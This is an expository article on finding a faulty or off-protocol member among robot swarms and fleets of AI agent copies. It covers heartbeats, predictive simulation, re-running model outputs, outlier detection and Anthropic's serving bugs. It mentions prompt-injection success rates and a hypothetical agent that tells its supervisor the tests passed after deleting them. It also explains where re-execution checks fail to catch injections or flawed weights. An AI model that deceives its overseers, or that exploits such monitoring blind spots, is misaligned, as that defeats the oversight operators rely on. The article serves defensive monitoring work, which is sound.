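# Detecting a single misbehaving agent among many copies of an AI system

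## One deviating member among many, and why redundancy is not enough

Detecting a misbehaving member in a group of near-identical machines is a problem in swarm robotics and, more recently, in running AI agents (AI models that use software tools to do things like search the web or edit files). Most members do what the operator intends, but the operator has to find the one or few that don't among hundreds or thousands that look much the same from outside.

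A *swarm* is a group of many robots that coordinate through local sensing and communication, with no central controller. An *instance*, or copy, of an AI model is one running session of it. Each instance has its own context (the text the model works from), tools and task, but all instances normally share the same weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model responds. A *fleet* is all the instances of a system that one operator runs at the same time. A member is *off-protocol* when it behaves outside the rules or task the operator set, whatever the cause.

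Fleets of agents are already large. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a system of cooperating agents settled a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. The group that found the answer had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once. Over about 88 hours, the agents sent 2.7 million messages, or eight to nine a second on average, and wrote about 130 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). If one agent in a thousand had strayed, a supervisor would have had to find about ten in that traffic. OpenAI also moved the agents to a newer version of the model partway through, so the supervisor might have had to revise its picture of normal behaviour.

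How hard it is to find a faulty member depends a good deal on what that member can still do. A *crash fault*, such as a dead robot or a hung AI session, stops the member entirely, and its silence reveals the fault. A *partial fault* disables some functions and leaves others working, as when a robot's wheels seize but its radio keeps transmitting. A *Byzantine* member may behave in any way, including lying and telling different members different things. In *Towards the Application of Swarm Intelligence in Safety Critical Systems*, Winfield, Harper and Nembrini apply the term to robots that actively thwart the behaviour their designers want from the swarm. An AI agent would also be Byzantine if it told its supervisor that all the tests had passed but told a teammate that it had deleted them.

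Detection can be *endogenous*, where a member detects its own fault, or *exogenous*, where others detect it. A robot can often check its own battery, but it cannot report anything if its processor is dead. Similarly, an operator cannot count on an AI instance to report that it is following an attacker's planted instructions. Cases like these mostly require exogenous detection.

### How copies of one model come to differ

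Instances with identical weights can behave differently, because what an instance does next also depends on everything in its context, random sampling, and the hardware and software it runs on.

The random draw is the most ordinary of these. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) trace its effects in *The Token Not Taken*. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, and a decoder usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The agent's software reads the resulting text as an action, carries it out, and adds the outcome to the context for the next round. A different draw early on can therefore change the action, the outcome and all the context that follows. In one of their examples, several runs receive the same message from a customer. One asks a clarifying question, another checks the account first, and another recommends handing the case to a human. None of them has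 necessarily broken a rule, so any detector must allow for this much variation among well-behaved members.

Context can go wrong while the weights stay intact. In March 2026 Anthropic shipped a change to its coding agent, Claude Code, that was meant to clear old reasoning once from any session left idle for more than an hour. As Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains, a bug made the software clear it again on every later turn. Affected sessions continued working with less and less record of why they had made their earlier choices, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool use. This is a clear example of a partial fault, because only sessions with a certain history had it and those sessions kept talking and editing code. Two other changes were hurting the product in the same period, and the company at first found the complaints hard to distinguish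 from normal variation in user feedback. The bug had also passed human and automated code review, and finding its cause took over a week.

An attacker can also write to the context. In a *prompt injection*, someone plants an instruction in a web page, email or file, and an agent that reads it takes it for a command. How often this works varies widely by model. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, tested three open models on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for agents that use tools. Without hardware faults, the injections succeeded in 2.6% of cases against one model, 32.7% against another and 51.3% against the third. Those rates count only runs in which the agent encountered the injection and also completed its assigned task correctly, so many of the compromised agents would have looked fine to anyone checking the finished work.

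Rubey and colleagues mainly studied what happens to an agent when memory errors corrupt the model. In each of more than 4,300 runs, they flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight and left it corrupted for the whole run. Much of the damage was easy to spot. Some agents repeated a single token until they hit their output limit, and others issued malformed tool calls, which they sometimes noticed and corrected. In a few runs, though, the agent stayed fluent and issued commands that were valid but wrong. It misread a number, changed a transaction without justification, or escalated a problem to the wrong place. The researchers also took one fault that had caused a prompt injection to succeed and replayed it across all the AgentDojo tasks. The attack success rate rose from 31% to 43%, while the share of tasks done correctly barely changed (56% before, 58% after). Averaged over all the random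 faults, susceptibility to injection hardly changed. The replayed fault was a hand-picked bad case, so it shows only that such faults exist.

Faults in the surrounding infrastructure can affect many more sessions. InfoQ (2025) summarised three overlapping bugs that degraded Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025. One sent requests to the wrong servers, affecting 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour. Another, a misconfiguration, corrupted output on some chips, and the third, a compiler bug, interfered with the choice of tokens. The symptoms differed by platform, and the reports did not indicate a single cause.

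Finally, the copies may not share the same weights. A company that rents a model through an online interface sees only the text it gets back. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers a provider that secretly answers a fraction of requests with a cheaper model, which no single response can reveal. Even honest providers run the same model in different ways. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) compared services that offered nominally the same model at different numerical precision. Using only the text, it told the services apart perfectly for one model but only modestly better than chance for another. The services differed in provider as well as precision, so the differences in their text may not come from precision.

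Causes also differ in how many copies they affect at once. An unlucky draw affects one instance, a poisoned web page affects whichever instances read it, and a corrupted weight in a server's memory affects every instance that uses that memory. A flaw in the shared weights affects the whole fleet, so no copy stands out.

### The belief that fault tolerance comes free

Early work on robot swarms took roughly the view that a large enough group can absorb a few bad members, which an operator might see as a reason to ignore the problem. Winfield and colleagues wrote that fault tolerance in swarms "comes for free", with no special effort by the designer, because swarms have many identical units working in parallel and no commander whose loss would stop everything.

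*Safety in Numbers* (Winfield and Nembrini, 2005) sets out a simple formula for the probability that a robot swarm fails, then rejects it because it assumes that one working robot is enough to do the job. In many swarms, a lone robot can do nothing useful. The formula also assumes that each robot fails independently with probability p, so a swarm of N robots fails only if every robot does, which has probability pᴺ. With p = 0.1 and ten robots, that is one in ten billion.

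Winfield and Nembrini listed everything that could break in one robot and worked out how each fault would affect the swarm. The robots kept together by short-range radio, turned back when they began to lose contact with their neighbours, and surrounded a target. Winfield and Nembrini considered six kinds of fault and five things the swarm had to do, which makes 30 combinations. Fifteen had no effect on the swarm, nine had a minor effect and six had a serious one. In all six serious cases, a robot could no longer travel but was still part of the radio network, so it held the others back. A total loss of power, the worst fault for the individual robot, did the swarm the least harm because the other robots simply drove round the one that had failed.

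They also tried a formula that keeps these two faults apart. If p₁ is the probability that a robot's motors fail while the rest of it works, and p₆ the probability that it fails completely, the reliability of the swarm is

R = (1 − p₁)ᴺ − p₆ᴺ

The second term shrinks as the swarm grows, which is the familiar benefit of redundancy. But the first term, the probability that no robot has become an anchor, also shrinks, and this lowers reliability. With p₆ = 0.1 and p₁ = 0.001, the best swarm size is between three and four robots. At 1,000 robots, the same formula gives a reliability of 0.37. Winfield and Nembrini urged caution about this result, reasonably, since the formula assumes that a single anchored robot is always fatal. They still concluded that swarms deserve to be called robust, but recommended that designers give robots a way to identify and isolate partly failed neighbours.

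Winfield (2008) is more optimistic in *Swarm Tolerance to Failure*. A video showed a swarm of ten robots, two of them with dead motors, in which the working robots eventually pulled free. Winfield took this single trial as a demonstration of a "very high level of fault tolerance".

### Ten robots and a beacon

Repeated trials gave worse results in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*. Bjerknes and Winfield used ten e-pucks, small wheeled laboratory robots, which had to travel as a group to an infrared beacon. No robot could sense the beacon's direction. Each had a sensor that detected only whether the beacon's light was reaching it, and robots at the front blocked the light from those behind.

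The swarm's movement towards the beacon resulted from two rules. A robot steered away from any neighbour that got too close, and robots in the light kept a slightly larger distance than robots in shadow. A robot that had gone 2.5 seconds without avoiding a neighbour turned towards the centre of the swarm, which it estimated from the infrared flashes of the robots around it. The difference in spacing slowly moved the whole group towards the beacon. The effect did not appear with fewer than five robots.

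A partly failed robot is so troublesome because of the second rule. If its motors die but its electronics stay on, it keeps flashing. The other robots' sensors register its flashes like any other member's, so the robots keep turning back towards it even as the beacon effect draws them away. The group has to pull hard enough to break this attraction. A robot with no power doesn't flash, so it doesn't attract the others in this way.

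Bjerknes and Winfield deliberately caused failures, with ten runs for each case, and measured the time from each failure until the last moving robot had escaped the failed one. Their baseline was the time the swarm would need to leave a robot behind if the failure did not slow the swarm down.

| Failure in a swarm of ten | Mean escape time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no slowing | 328 s | 174 s |
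| One complete failure | 387 s | 132 s |
| Two complete failures | 453 s | 172 s |
| One partial failure (motors only) | 879 s | 417 s |
| Two partial failures | 1,279 s | None given; 6 of 10 runs reached the beacon |

One completely failed robot delayed the swarm by about a minute, which is small compared with the variation between runs. One robot whose motors had failed but which still sent signals delayed it by more than nine minutes. With two such robots, four of the ten runs ended in complete breakdown, and in the other six as many as three healthy robots stayed behind with the failed ones. The mean escape time of 1,279 seconds presumably covers only the successful runs, since a swarm that never gets away has no escape time, so it makes the swarm's performance look better than it was. Ten runs per case is a small sample, but the gap between 387 seconds with one completely failed robot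 and 879 seconds with one that still signalled is wide and consistent with the mechanism.

### Why a larger swarm does worse

Would more robots help? Bjerknes and Winfield began with a standard model from reliability engineering, the *k-out-of-N* system, which works as long as at least k of its N parts work. If robots fail independently at a constant rate, the chance that one of them is still working at time t is p = e^(−t/MTBF), where MTBF is the mean time before failure. The chance that at least k of them are working is

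P(k, N, t) = Σ C(N, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = N

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i robots out of N. Each term in the sum is the probability that exactly i robots are working. With ten robots, k = 5 and an MTBF of eight hours, reliability begins to fall quickly after about 100 minutes.

If k stayed at five, adding robots would push that point further out. But this version of the model leaves out a failed robot's effect on the rest. Bjerknes and Winfield therefore raised k to 90% of N, because the ten-robot swarm always recovered from one partial failure but often failed to recover from two. They also asked how the escape time, which they call self-repair time, depends on the size of the swarm.

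A roughly circular swarm of N robots has a diameter proportional to √N. Because a robot can fail anywhere in the swarm, the swarm has to move half its diameter on average to leave that robot behind. Larger swarms of this kind also move more slowly, at a speed proportional to 1/√N. Dividing the distance by the speed gives a self-repair time proportional to N. The measured time for ten robots was 879 seconds, or 87.9 seconds per robot in the swarm.

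As the number of robots grows, failures become more frequent and each takes longer to escape. If each robot has a mean time between failures of eight hours, a group of ten has a failure every 48 minutes on average and needs about 15 minutes to escape from it. A group of forty has one every 12 minutes on average and needs nearly an hour.

With the self-repair time as t, the k-out-of-N formula gives the probability that no more than a tenth of the robots fail while the swarm frees itself once. This probability is 0.97 for 10 robots, 0.89 for 20 and about 0.5 for 40. At 100 robots it is practically zero, because an escape would take almost two and a half hours and about 26 robots would fail in that time. More reliable robots allow a larger swarm but don't remove the problem. With an MTBF of 24 hours, reliability is 0.9 at 70 robots instead of 20.

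The exact figure of 40 deserves little weight. Bjerknes and Winfield studied one task, and their failure trials used ten real robots. They extrapolated the 90% threshold from those ten and say it may not hold for larger swarms. The MTBF comes from another team's records of 13 robots from three manufacturers. They had no systematic data for their own e-pucks and suspected that these failed more often. However, the model also treats every failure as the worst kind, which makes the swarm look less reliable. They argue that one counterexample is enough to refute the assumption that swarms are inherently robust and scalable. That seems right, but one counterexample doesn't show how common the problem is.

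Their argument also applies only to what they call team work, where the result depends on members interacting. If each member can finish its job alone, a faulty one mostly spoils its own share. Some AI fleets work that way, but in others, including the one OpenAI set to work on fluid flow, agents exchange messages and build on one another's results. AI agents can't physically drag one another back, so neither the 87.9 seconds nor the linear growth carries over to software. The anchoring robot still has a software counterpart, an agent that has lost some ability or part of its instructions and keeps sending messages that the others treat as normal.

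Bjerknes and Winfield thought robots would need new behaviours for actively dealing with failed neighbours, something like an immune response, and expected this to be necessary in swarms of fewer than a hundred. They divided the problem into how one robot can reliably detect that another has failed and what it can then do about it. They thought detection might be very difficult for the partial failures that had done the most damage, since a partly failed robot still does much of what a healthy one does.

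## Checking a member against its expected behaviour

Bjerknes and Winfield left open how one robot could detect that another had partly failed. The simplest check is to have each member send a regular signal, often called a *heartbeat*, while it is working, and to treat the signal's absence as a failure. More demanding checks involve predicting where a robot should go, or working out exactly what a program should have produced. None of these checks requires comparing a member's behaviour with that of the others.

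### Waiting for a flash

Christensen, O'Grady and Dorigo (2009), in *From Fireflies to Fault-Tolerant Swarms of Robots*, modelled their heartbeat on fireflies, some species of which flash in unison. Their robots, called s-bots, were about 12 centimetres across and had a ring of coloured lights, a 360-degree camera and a gripper.

Each robot flashes its lights at regular intervals and adjusts its timing to the flashes it sees nearby. In the usual mathematical model of fireflies, each insect has an internal clock that runs up to a fixed value, then the insect flashes and the clock restarts. Seeing a neighbour's flash moves the clock forward a little, and eventually the whole group flashes together, although no member leads and each sees only those around it. Once the robots are synchronised, any robot that stays dark when its neighbours flash counts as failed. Synchrony makes the check easy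 because an observer has one flash time to watch for instead of a separate rhythm for each neighbour.

The s-bots also responded to the faults they detected. *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems* (Millard, 2016) describes how working robots drove to the dark robot and gripped it, and after 15 seconds it resumed normal operation as if repaired. Christensen and colleagues report that the method identified failed robots correctly and promptly, both on real robots and in simulation, and that a swarm with this pretend repair survived relatively high failure rates. Because the pretend repair always works and takes 15 seconds, the survival result is better evidence for the detection method than for how well a swarm would survive in the field.

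Anyone using a heartbeat has to choose how long to wait before raising an alarm. A camera can miss a flash because another robot is in the way, so it makes sense to wait for several missed flashes in a row. If an observer misses a healthy neighbour's flash with probability q, and the misses are independent, it misses m in a row with probability qᵐ. With q = 0.05 and m = 3, that is one in 8,000, but the observer has to wait three periods instead of one. Blocked views tend to last for a while, though, so the real rate of false alarms would be higher.

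A more serious weakness is that a robot with dead motors can still flash normally. Millard points out that in the beacon task such robots would still anchor the swarm, because their lights keep working. The heartbeat therefore detects total failures, which did that swarm little harm, but misses the partial failures that stranded it. A program that only checks whether each AI instance still responds has the same problem. It would have missed the Claude Code sessions that kept losing their earlier reasoning, because they responded throughout.

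Christensen offers a partial remedy in *Fault Detection in Autonomous Robots*: a robot that detects a fault in itself can deliberately stop flashing. The heartbeat then also shows the result of a self-check. To build the self-check, Christensen trained small neural networks on recordings of real robots, some working normally and some with faults that the experimenters had introduced.

According to Millard, the network took in a robot's current and recent sensor readings and motor commands, and produced a number between 0 and 1. A number above a threshold meant "faulty". The faults were motors that stopped, or that ran at a random fixed speed whatever the commands. Across three tasks (tracing the edge of a dark patch, following another robot, and gripping another robot), the networks reliably detected these faults within seconds, with varying numbers of false alarms. They could not detect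 a stopped motor during the wait between gripping the other robot and letting go, because the control program was sending the motor no commands and a dead motor looked the same as an idle one.

A network trained in this way recognises the faults in its training data and may mistake others for normal behaviour. Each new task also needs new recordings. A robot can wrongly diagnose itself as faulty when another robot has failed, because a follower whose leader has broken down gets strange sensor readings too.

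In a variant with two robots, the leader checked the follower for faults. The follower was supposed to stay 35 centimetres behind, and the leader waited if it fell back. The leader's network used only the leader's own readings and commands, which changed in recognisable ways when the follower's motors failed. Millard considers this attractive because the check doesn't rely on messages from the robot under suspicion. But the network still needed examples of each fault beforehand, and the method covered only two robots, not a swarm.

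### Predicting where a robot should be

Examples of normal behaviour are hard to collect in advance because what is normal depends on the surroundings. A robot that avoids obstacles drives straight across an empty arena and turns constantly in a crowded one. Millard therefore computed the expected behaviour afresh for each situation. Every robot carries a small internal copy of the world, in which it simulates its neighbours. It then compares the simulated behaviour with what they actually did.

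Millard's first version placed a simulated robot at the real robot's position and heading, ran the simulation forward to predict where the robot would go, and measured the distance between the real robot and the average predicted position. A large distance indicated a fault. He tried this with an e-puck, the small robot that Bjerknes and Winfield also used, in a closed circular arena where an overhead system tracked it.

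A simulation drifts away from reality even when the robot is working properly. An error of two degrees in a robot's heading puts the prediction about 3.5 centimetres off after a metre of travel. If the real robot touches a wall that the simulated one just misses, the two paths separate completely. Millard therefore restarted the simulation from the robot's true position at intervals, and compared intervals of 5, 10 and 15 seconds. Short intervals keep the drift small but leave a fault little time to show. Just after a restart, a robot with dead motors is still close to its predicted position, and a robot with a broken distance sensor may look fine until it hits something.

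In the revised version, an observing robot instead simulates a period that has already passed and compares its neighbour's expected final position with its actual one. Because random noise makes each run end somewhere slightly different, the robot repeats the simulation and then needs a rule for deciding whether the actual position is consistent with the simulated ones.

Millard used *kernel density estimation*, a standard way of turning scattered points into a smooth map of how likely each place is. It puts a small bump on each simulated endpoint and averages the bumps. With n simulated endpoints x₁ to xₙ, the estimated density at the true endpoint v is

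f(v) = (1/n) · Σ K(v − xᵢ), summed from i = 1 to n

where K is the shape of the bump, highest at the centre and fading with distance. A calculation based on Bayes' rule then classifies the endpoint as normal or anomalous, and an adjustable factor sets how strict the test is. This handles a case that defeats the distance to the average. Suppose a healthy robot could pass an obstacle on either side, so that half of the simulated runs end on the left and half on the right. The average lies in between, where no healthy robot would be, and a robot stuck there would look perfectly normal to the first version. The density map is low in the middle, so the revised version can flag it.

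Millard tested the revised system on a simulated swarm that gathered in one place using the same spacing rules as the beacon experiment. He varied the number of faulty robots, the size of the swarm, the length of the time window, the noise in measured positions and headings, and the share of radio messages lost. Because the "real" robots in these tests were also simulated, the internal model differed from the world only by the noise he added. The trials with a physical e-puck are better evidence on drift, but they involved a single robot with no neighbours to influence it. In a swarm, a neighbour may be reacting to a robot that the observer can't see, so its behaviour will differ from the prediction even though it isn't faulty. Millard suggested smoothing the results over several successive checks to remove isolated false alarms, but this would also delay real alarms.

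The amount of computing each robot does depends on how many neighbours it simulates and how often it repeats each run. It doesn't depend directly on the size of the swarm, as long as each robot still has about the same number of neighbours in range as the swarm grows.

*Predictive Fault Tolerance for Autonomous Robot Swarms* (2023) criticises this line of work for being reactive. The heartbeat and Millard's simulations both respond only after a fault has suddenly appeared in a robot. The same research group had earlier built a system that diagnosed each new fault by its statistical similarity to faults the swarm had already resolved. That system was also reactive, and it assumed that robots could repair one another in the field. The group now aims to anticipate failures, which would suit parts that wear out gradually. This approach would help less against a sudden cause such as a planted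 instruction, which may change an AI agent's behaviour from one step to the next.

### Running the same input again

A robot's path is hard to predict mostly because of physical effects such as wheel slip, noise and collisions. Millard describes a check by Khadidos and colleagues that covers only the robot's control program, which is much easier to predict. Each robot broadcasts its sensor readings and motor speeds. Every neighbour runs the reported readings through its own copy of the same control program and compares the resulting speeds with the reported ones. A large difference means something has gone wrong in the sender's controller.

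The method detected one kind of fault, noise added to a robot's navigation. It cannot detect a broken sensor, because a working controller fed false readings still produces the right speeds for those readings. It also assumes that the broadcasts are truthful. A Byzantine robot could send readings and speeds that match each other while doing something else, so an observer would have to check the reported speeds against the robot's visible movement.

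An AI instance suits this kind of check better than a robot does, because an operator can store everything the model works from: the context, the weights, the settings and the random numbers behind each choice of token. A trusted machine can run the stored input through the model again and compare the outputs. It doesn't have to repeat the agent's actions, since the log already holds what each tool returned. A customer who rents a model over the internet usually can't run this check, because it requires the weights.

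In principle the two outputs should be identical, but they often differ because computers round numbers, and the order in which they add them can change the result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6, but (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001. A language model does a huge number of these additions, and their order can depend on the chip and on how many other requests it is handling. These differences rarely matter unless two possible tokens are almost tied. Then they can change which token the model picks, and every later token follows from a different text, so two machines that are working properly can give quite different answers.

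A verifier can check each token separately, so that a near-tie between possible tokens causes only one mismatch. At every position in the original output, it computes the scores that the model gives to the possible next tokens, based on the recorded text before that point. Checking is also faster than generating the text again, because the verifier already has all the tokens and can process them together, whereas a model generating text has to produce them in sequence.

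The random draw needs similar care. One standard method of drawing a token adds a random number to each token's score and picks the highest total. If the operator has stored the seed from which the software generated those numbers, the verifier can recreate them. It can then measure how far the recorded token y fell short of winning:

gap = max over j of (zⱼ + Gⱼ) − (z_y + G_y)

Here zⱼ is the score of token j and Gⱼ is its random number. Suppose the totals for three tokens are 2.30, 2.29 and −0.90. If the original run chose the second token, the gap is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If it chose the third, the gap is 3.20, and something other than rounding caused the choice.

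A badly corrupted model should produce large gaps quickly. A slightly altered one, such as a version with its weights stored less precisely, may produce only small gaps, but more often than usual, so the verifier has to count them over a long text. As an invented example, suppose a sound machine disagrees with the verifier at 1% of positions and an altered model at 2%. If the positions are independent, by a standard calculation the verifier needs about 2,900 tokens to hold false alarms to one in 1,000 and misses to one in 20. If the altered model disagrees at only 1.1% of positions, the verifier needs about a quarter of a million tokens.

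Re-running everything would be expensive, but an operator can re-run a random sample. If it checks a share r of a member's outputs, and each check of a bad output exposes it with probability d, the chance of catching the member within m bad outputs is

P = 1 − (1 − r·d)ᵐ

OpenAI's agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on the fluid-flow problem, or about 270 each if there were 10,000 agents throughout. Checking 1% of the messages would mean about 27,000 re-runs. If each check were certain to expose a faulty computation, an agent whose every message came from one would have a 93% chance of being caught at least once, while an agent that went wrong in only one message would have a 1% chance. Neither chance depends on the size of the fleet, and the number of re-runs grows in proportion to it. This scales much better than the swarm Bjerknes and Winfield studied, where each failure caused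 more trouble as failures became more numerous.

### What counts as a trusted machine

A processor can return a wrong result without raising an error, which engineers call *silent data corruption*. The program keeps running, the machine still responds to heartbeat checks, and the damage appears only in the output, if at all. Re-execution works well for this kind of fault, provided the second run uses different hardware, because a defective chip may make the same mistake twice. If the error is intermittent, the two runs will disagree, but this alone doesn't show which is wrong, so a third run on another machine may be necessary.

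Corrupted memory is a similar case. Rubey and colleagues made an agent easier to hijack by corrupting one weight. That agent would probably have passed a test of its finished work, but a verifier with an intact copy of the weights could catch it at the first token where the corruption made a clear difference.

The two machines should ideally differ in software as well, because a flaw in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a particular chip, will affect every machine that uses it. But different chips and compilers also round numbers differently. A more independent verifier therefore has to allow for larger harmless differences between the two machines' results, which makes a small real fault harder to detect.

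### Three bugs in Anthropic's servers

The serving bugs that degraded Claude in August and September 2025 show how long a fault can last in a fleet that looks healthy. An unofficial summary of the company's account, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, dates the first bug to 5 August, when some Sonnet 4 requests began going to servers set up for a forthcoming version with a much longer context. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A load balancing change on 29 August increased the share, which peaked at 16% two days later.

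Once the bug had sent a request to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too, so some users got a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

Two more bugs appeared while the first was still active. According to InfoQ, one was a misconfiguration of some servers that corrupted output from Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 between 25 and 28 August, and from Sonnet 4 until 2 September. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that users saw odd characters or broken code. The other, a compiler bug, affected requests to Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks and made the system choose worse responses more often than it should have.

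Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the bug began, and finished distributing the fix on 18 September. On 12 September, it announced in its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes and put mitigations in place for each. That day it also added Opus 3 to the list of models affected by one of the bugs. According to The Decoder, Anthropic admitted that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

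An ordinary quality test could miss the early stage because so few requests were affected. If 0.8% of requests go wrong, the average score can fall by at most 0.8 percentage points, even if all of those answers are useless. On a test that the model normally passes 90% of the time, it takes about 5,600 questions for a fall of that size to reach twice the standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. The real fall would be smaller if, as is likely, the misrouted requests still got many things right. The test would also have to send its questions through the same routing as customers' requests, or it would show no fall at all.

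Re-running a sample of requests compares each answer with what the model should have produced for that request, so the faults aren't averaged away. If 0.8% of requests are affected, a random sample of 373 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If 16% are affected, 18 are enough. Whether the operator would then recognise the fault depends on how much the wrong server changed the output. The odd characters would have been the easiest to catch, since a correctly working model would have given those tokens very low scores. The compiler bug would have been harder to catch, and a verifier using the same compiler might have missed it.

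Re-execution would show that an answer didn't come from the promised model and settings. It also wouldn't show whether the change was deliberate, because a bug and a deliberate substitution could leave the same mismatch. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's statement that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and that infrastructure bugs alone caused the problems.

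### When the recorded input is at fault

Khadidos and colleagues' check misses a broken sensor because the controller responds correctly to the false reading. Re-running an AI instance has the same weakness, which is serious for agents because so much of what they do depends on what they have read.

How much the check misses depends partly on where the recording starts. In the Claude Code sessions that lost their earlier reasoning, the model was given a context with pieces missing. If the operator stored that shortened context and ran it again, a sound machine would produce the same answer, and the check would miss the bug. To expose it, the operator would have to store the complete history and rebuild the context with software that didn't have the bug, because the faulty version would delete the same pieces again.

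The check also can't find a flaw that training left in the weights, because the trusted copy has the same flaw. It can't find a prompt injection either, because the web page or email containing the planted instruction is part of the recorded context. An intact model given the same context and random numbers will follow the instruction again, so the gap will be zero or close to it at every token. Many of the injections that Rubey and colleagues tried succeeded without a hardware fault, and re-running those sessions on a fault-free machine would have reproduced the attacks and reported no error.

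## Comparing a member's behaviour with that of the others

Re-running a hijacked AI session only reproduces the attack. But most other copies in the fleet probably never read the planted instruction, so an operator may be able to spot the hijacked one by comparing them. A *behavioural outlier* is a member whose observed behaviour differs from that of most others. Looking for outliers has a big advantage over predicting what a member should do, because nobody has to specify normal behaviour in advance. The group's behaviour is the standard, so the standard changes when the group moves on to another task.

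*Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms* (Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis, 2017) describes a detector of this kind that runs on every robot, with no central computer. Each robot watches its neighbours and reduces what it sees to six yes-or-no features. It then uses a model borrowed from immunology to work out which combinations of features are abnormal. Finally, the robots pool their verdicts.

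### Phase A: six features

The robots were simulated e-pucks, each with a sensor that measures the distance and direction of other robots up to a metre away. From these measurements an observer works out whether a neighbour:

1. had another robot within 15 cm for most of the past ten seconds;
2. had another robot between 15 and 30 cm away for most of that time;
3. travelled more than 15% of the distance it could have covered at top speed;
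4. turned while moving in more than 5% of sightings;
5. turned while moving, with another robot within 30 cm, in more than 5% of sightings;
6. turned while moving, with no robot within 30 cm, in more than 5% of sightings.

The six answers, written as ones and zeros, form a *feature vector* such as 111110. There are 2⁶, or 64, possible vectors.

For the last three features, an observer that has seen a neighbour D times and recorded X turns estimates the share as (X + 1)/(D + 2). This is a standard Bayesian estimate for an observer with no prior opinion, and it prevents a few sightings from producing an extreme result. In 100 sightings, three turns give an estimate of 3.9%, which leaves the feature off, and five give 5.9%, which switches it on.

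Observers get the turning data from the neighbour itself. Each robot calculates from its own wheels how sharply its rate of turning is changing, and broadcasts the figure. The observer multiplies this by the distance it has seen the neighbour travel (with both on a scale from 0 to 1), and records a turn if the product exceeds 0.1. A robot whose wheels slip without moving it therefore doesn't count as turning. However, a Byzantine robot could still broadcast whatever figure made it look ordinary.

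Single sightings are short and noisy, so observers exchange their vectors. Each robot decides the value of each feature by majority vote, counting each observer once. If five observers report that a robot has been moving and two report that it hasn't, feature 3 is on.

### Phase B: tolerating the common, attacking the rare

The immune system has to attack infections and spare the body's own tissue, although no cell stores a full description of that tissue. The *crossregulation model* explains this with two kinds of T cell. *Effector* cells can launch an attack, and *regulatory* cells restrain them. Both attach to a third kind of cell, which displays fragments of whatever it has picked up. An effector cell multiplies when no regulatory cell is attached to the same displaying cell, while a regulatory cell multiplies only when an effector cell is attached there too.

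The result depends on how common a fragment is. If few cells display it, the model always ends with only effector cells, which means an attack. If many cells display it, regulatory cells can take over, provided enough of them were present at the start. The simulated immune system therefore comes to tolerate the body's own tissue, which is abundant and always present, without being given a description of it beforehand.

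In the robot version, feature vectors take the place of fragments. Every robot runs its own copy of the model and creates displaying cells in proportion to the number of neighbours that show each vector. It adds equal numbers of new effector and regulatory cells for each vector present, then runs the equations forward. There is one type of T cell for each of the 64 vectors. The strength with which T cells of type i attach to vector j, their *affinity*, is

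θᵢⱼ = exp(−D(i, j) / c)

where D(i, j) is the number of features in which the two vectors differ, known as the Hamming distance, and c is 0.15. The affinity is 1 for identical vectors, about 0.0013 for vectors that differ in one feature, and less than two in a million for two features. A larger c would make T cells respond to a wider range of vectors.

To judge vector j, the robot adds up the cells of all 64 types, weighted by affinity:

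Eⱼ = Σ θᵢⱼ · Eᵢ  and  Rⱼ = Σ θᵢⱼ · Rᵢ

Here Eᵢ and Rᵢ are the numbers of effector and regulatory cells of type i. The robot tolerates the vector as normal if Rⱼ is greater than Eⱼ, and classifies it as abnormal if Eⱼ is greater.

Suppose an observer has ten neighbours that are supposed to gather in a cluster. Nine of them show 111110: they have others around them, they move, and they turn only when others are near. The tenth has dead motors and shows 110000. The common vector gets nine times as many displaying cells as the rare one, so its regulatory cells can take over, while those for the rare vector die out. Say the run ends with 200 effector and 5,000 regulatory cells of the common type, and 3,000 effector and 10 regulatory cells of the rare type. (These counts are invented, but the affinities are the model's.)

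The two vectors differ in three features, so the affinity between them is exp(−20), or about two in a billion. For the common vector, E is about 200 and R about 5,000, so the observer tolerates it. For the rare vector, E is about 3,000 and R only about 10, because the 5,000 regulatory cells of the common type add almost nothing. The observer therefore classifies the robot with dead motors as abnormal.

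In *Abnormality Detection in Multiagent Systems Inspired by the Adaptive Immune System*, Tarapore, Christensen and colleagues (2013) had earlier taken the model from immunology and used it to detect abnormal behaviour in simulations of simpler, point-like agents. They say that their version amounts to a majority rule with some margin for error. They argue that simply counting the agents with each vector would not work, because healthy agents spread over several vectors, some of them uncommon. Part of the margin comes from the affinity formula, through which a large regulatory population for one vector also increases tolerance of similar vectors. With c at 0.15, this effect is small. In the example above, a vector one feature away from the common one would gain about six regulatory cells, enough to change the result only in a close case, although T cells of related types also interact while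 the model runs.

### Phase C: from individual verdicts to a collective one

A robot classifies its neighbours ten times a second for nine seconds. It then votes "abnormal" on a neighbour if most of those 90 classifications were "abnormal". The robots have one second to exchange votes. Once a robot has received more than five votes on the same neighbour, it records the majority result as the swarm's decision, called a coalition, and passes it on. At the end of the second, every robot clears its list and the cycle starts again.

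Tarapore and colleagues chose the figure of five by trial, to limit false alarms. This figure also means a robot with very few neighbours may get no verdict. The nine-second period is adjustable too. In their tests, a longer period always reduced false alarms but delayed the detection of real faults, so the best setting depends on whether it is worse to repair a healthy robot or to leave a faulty one running.

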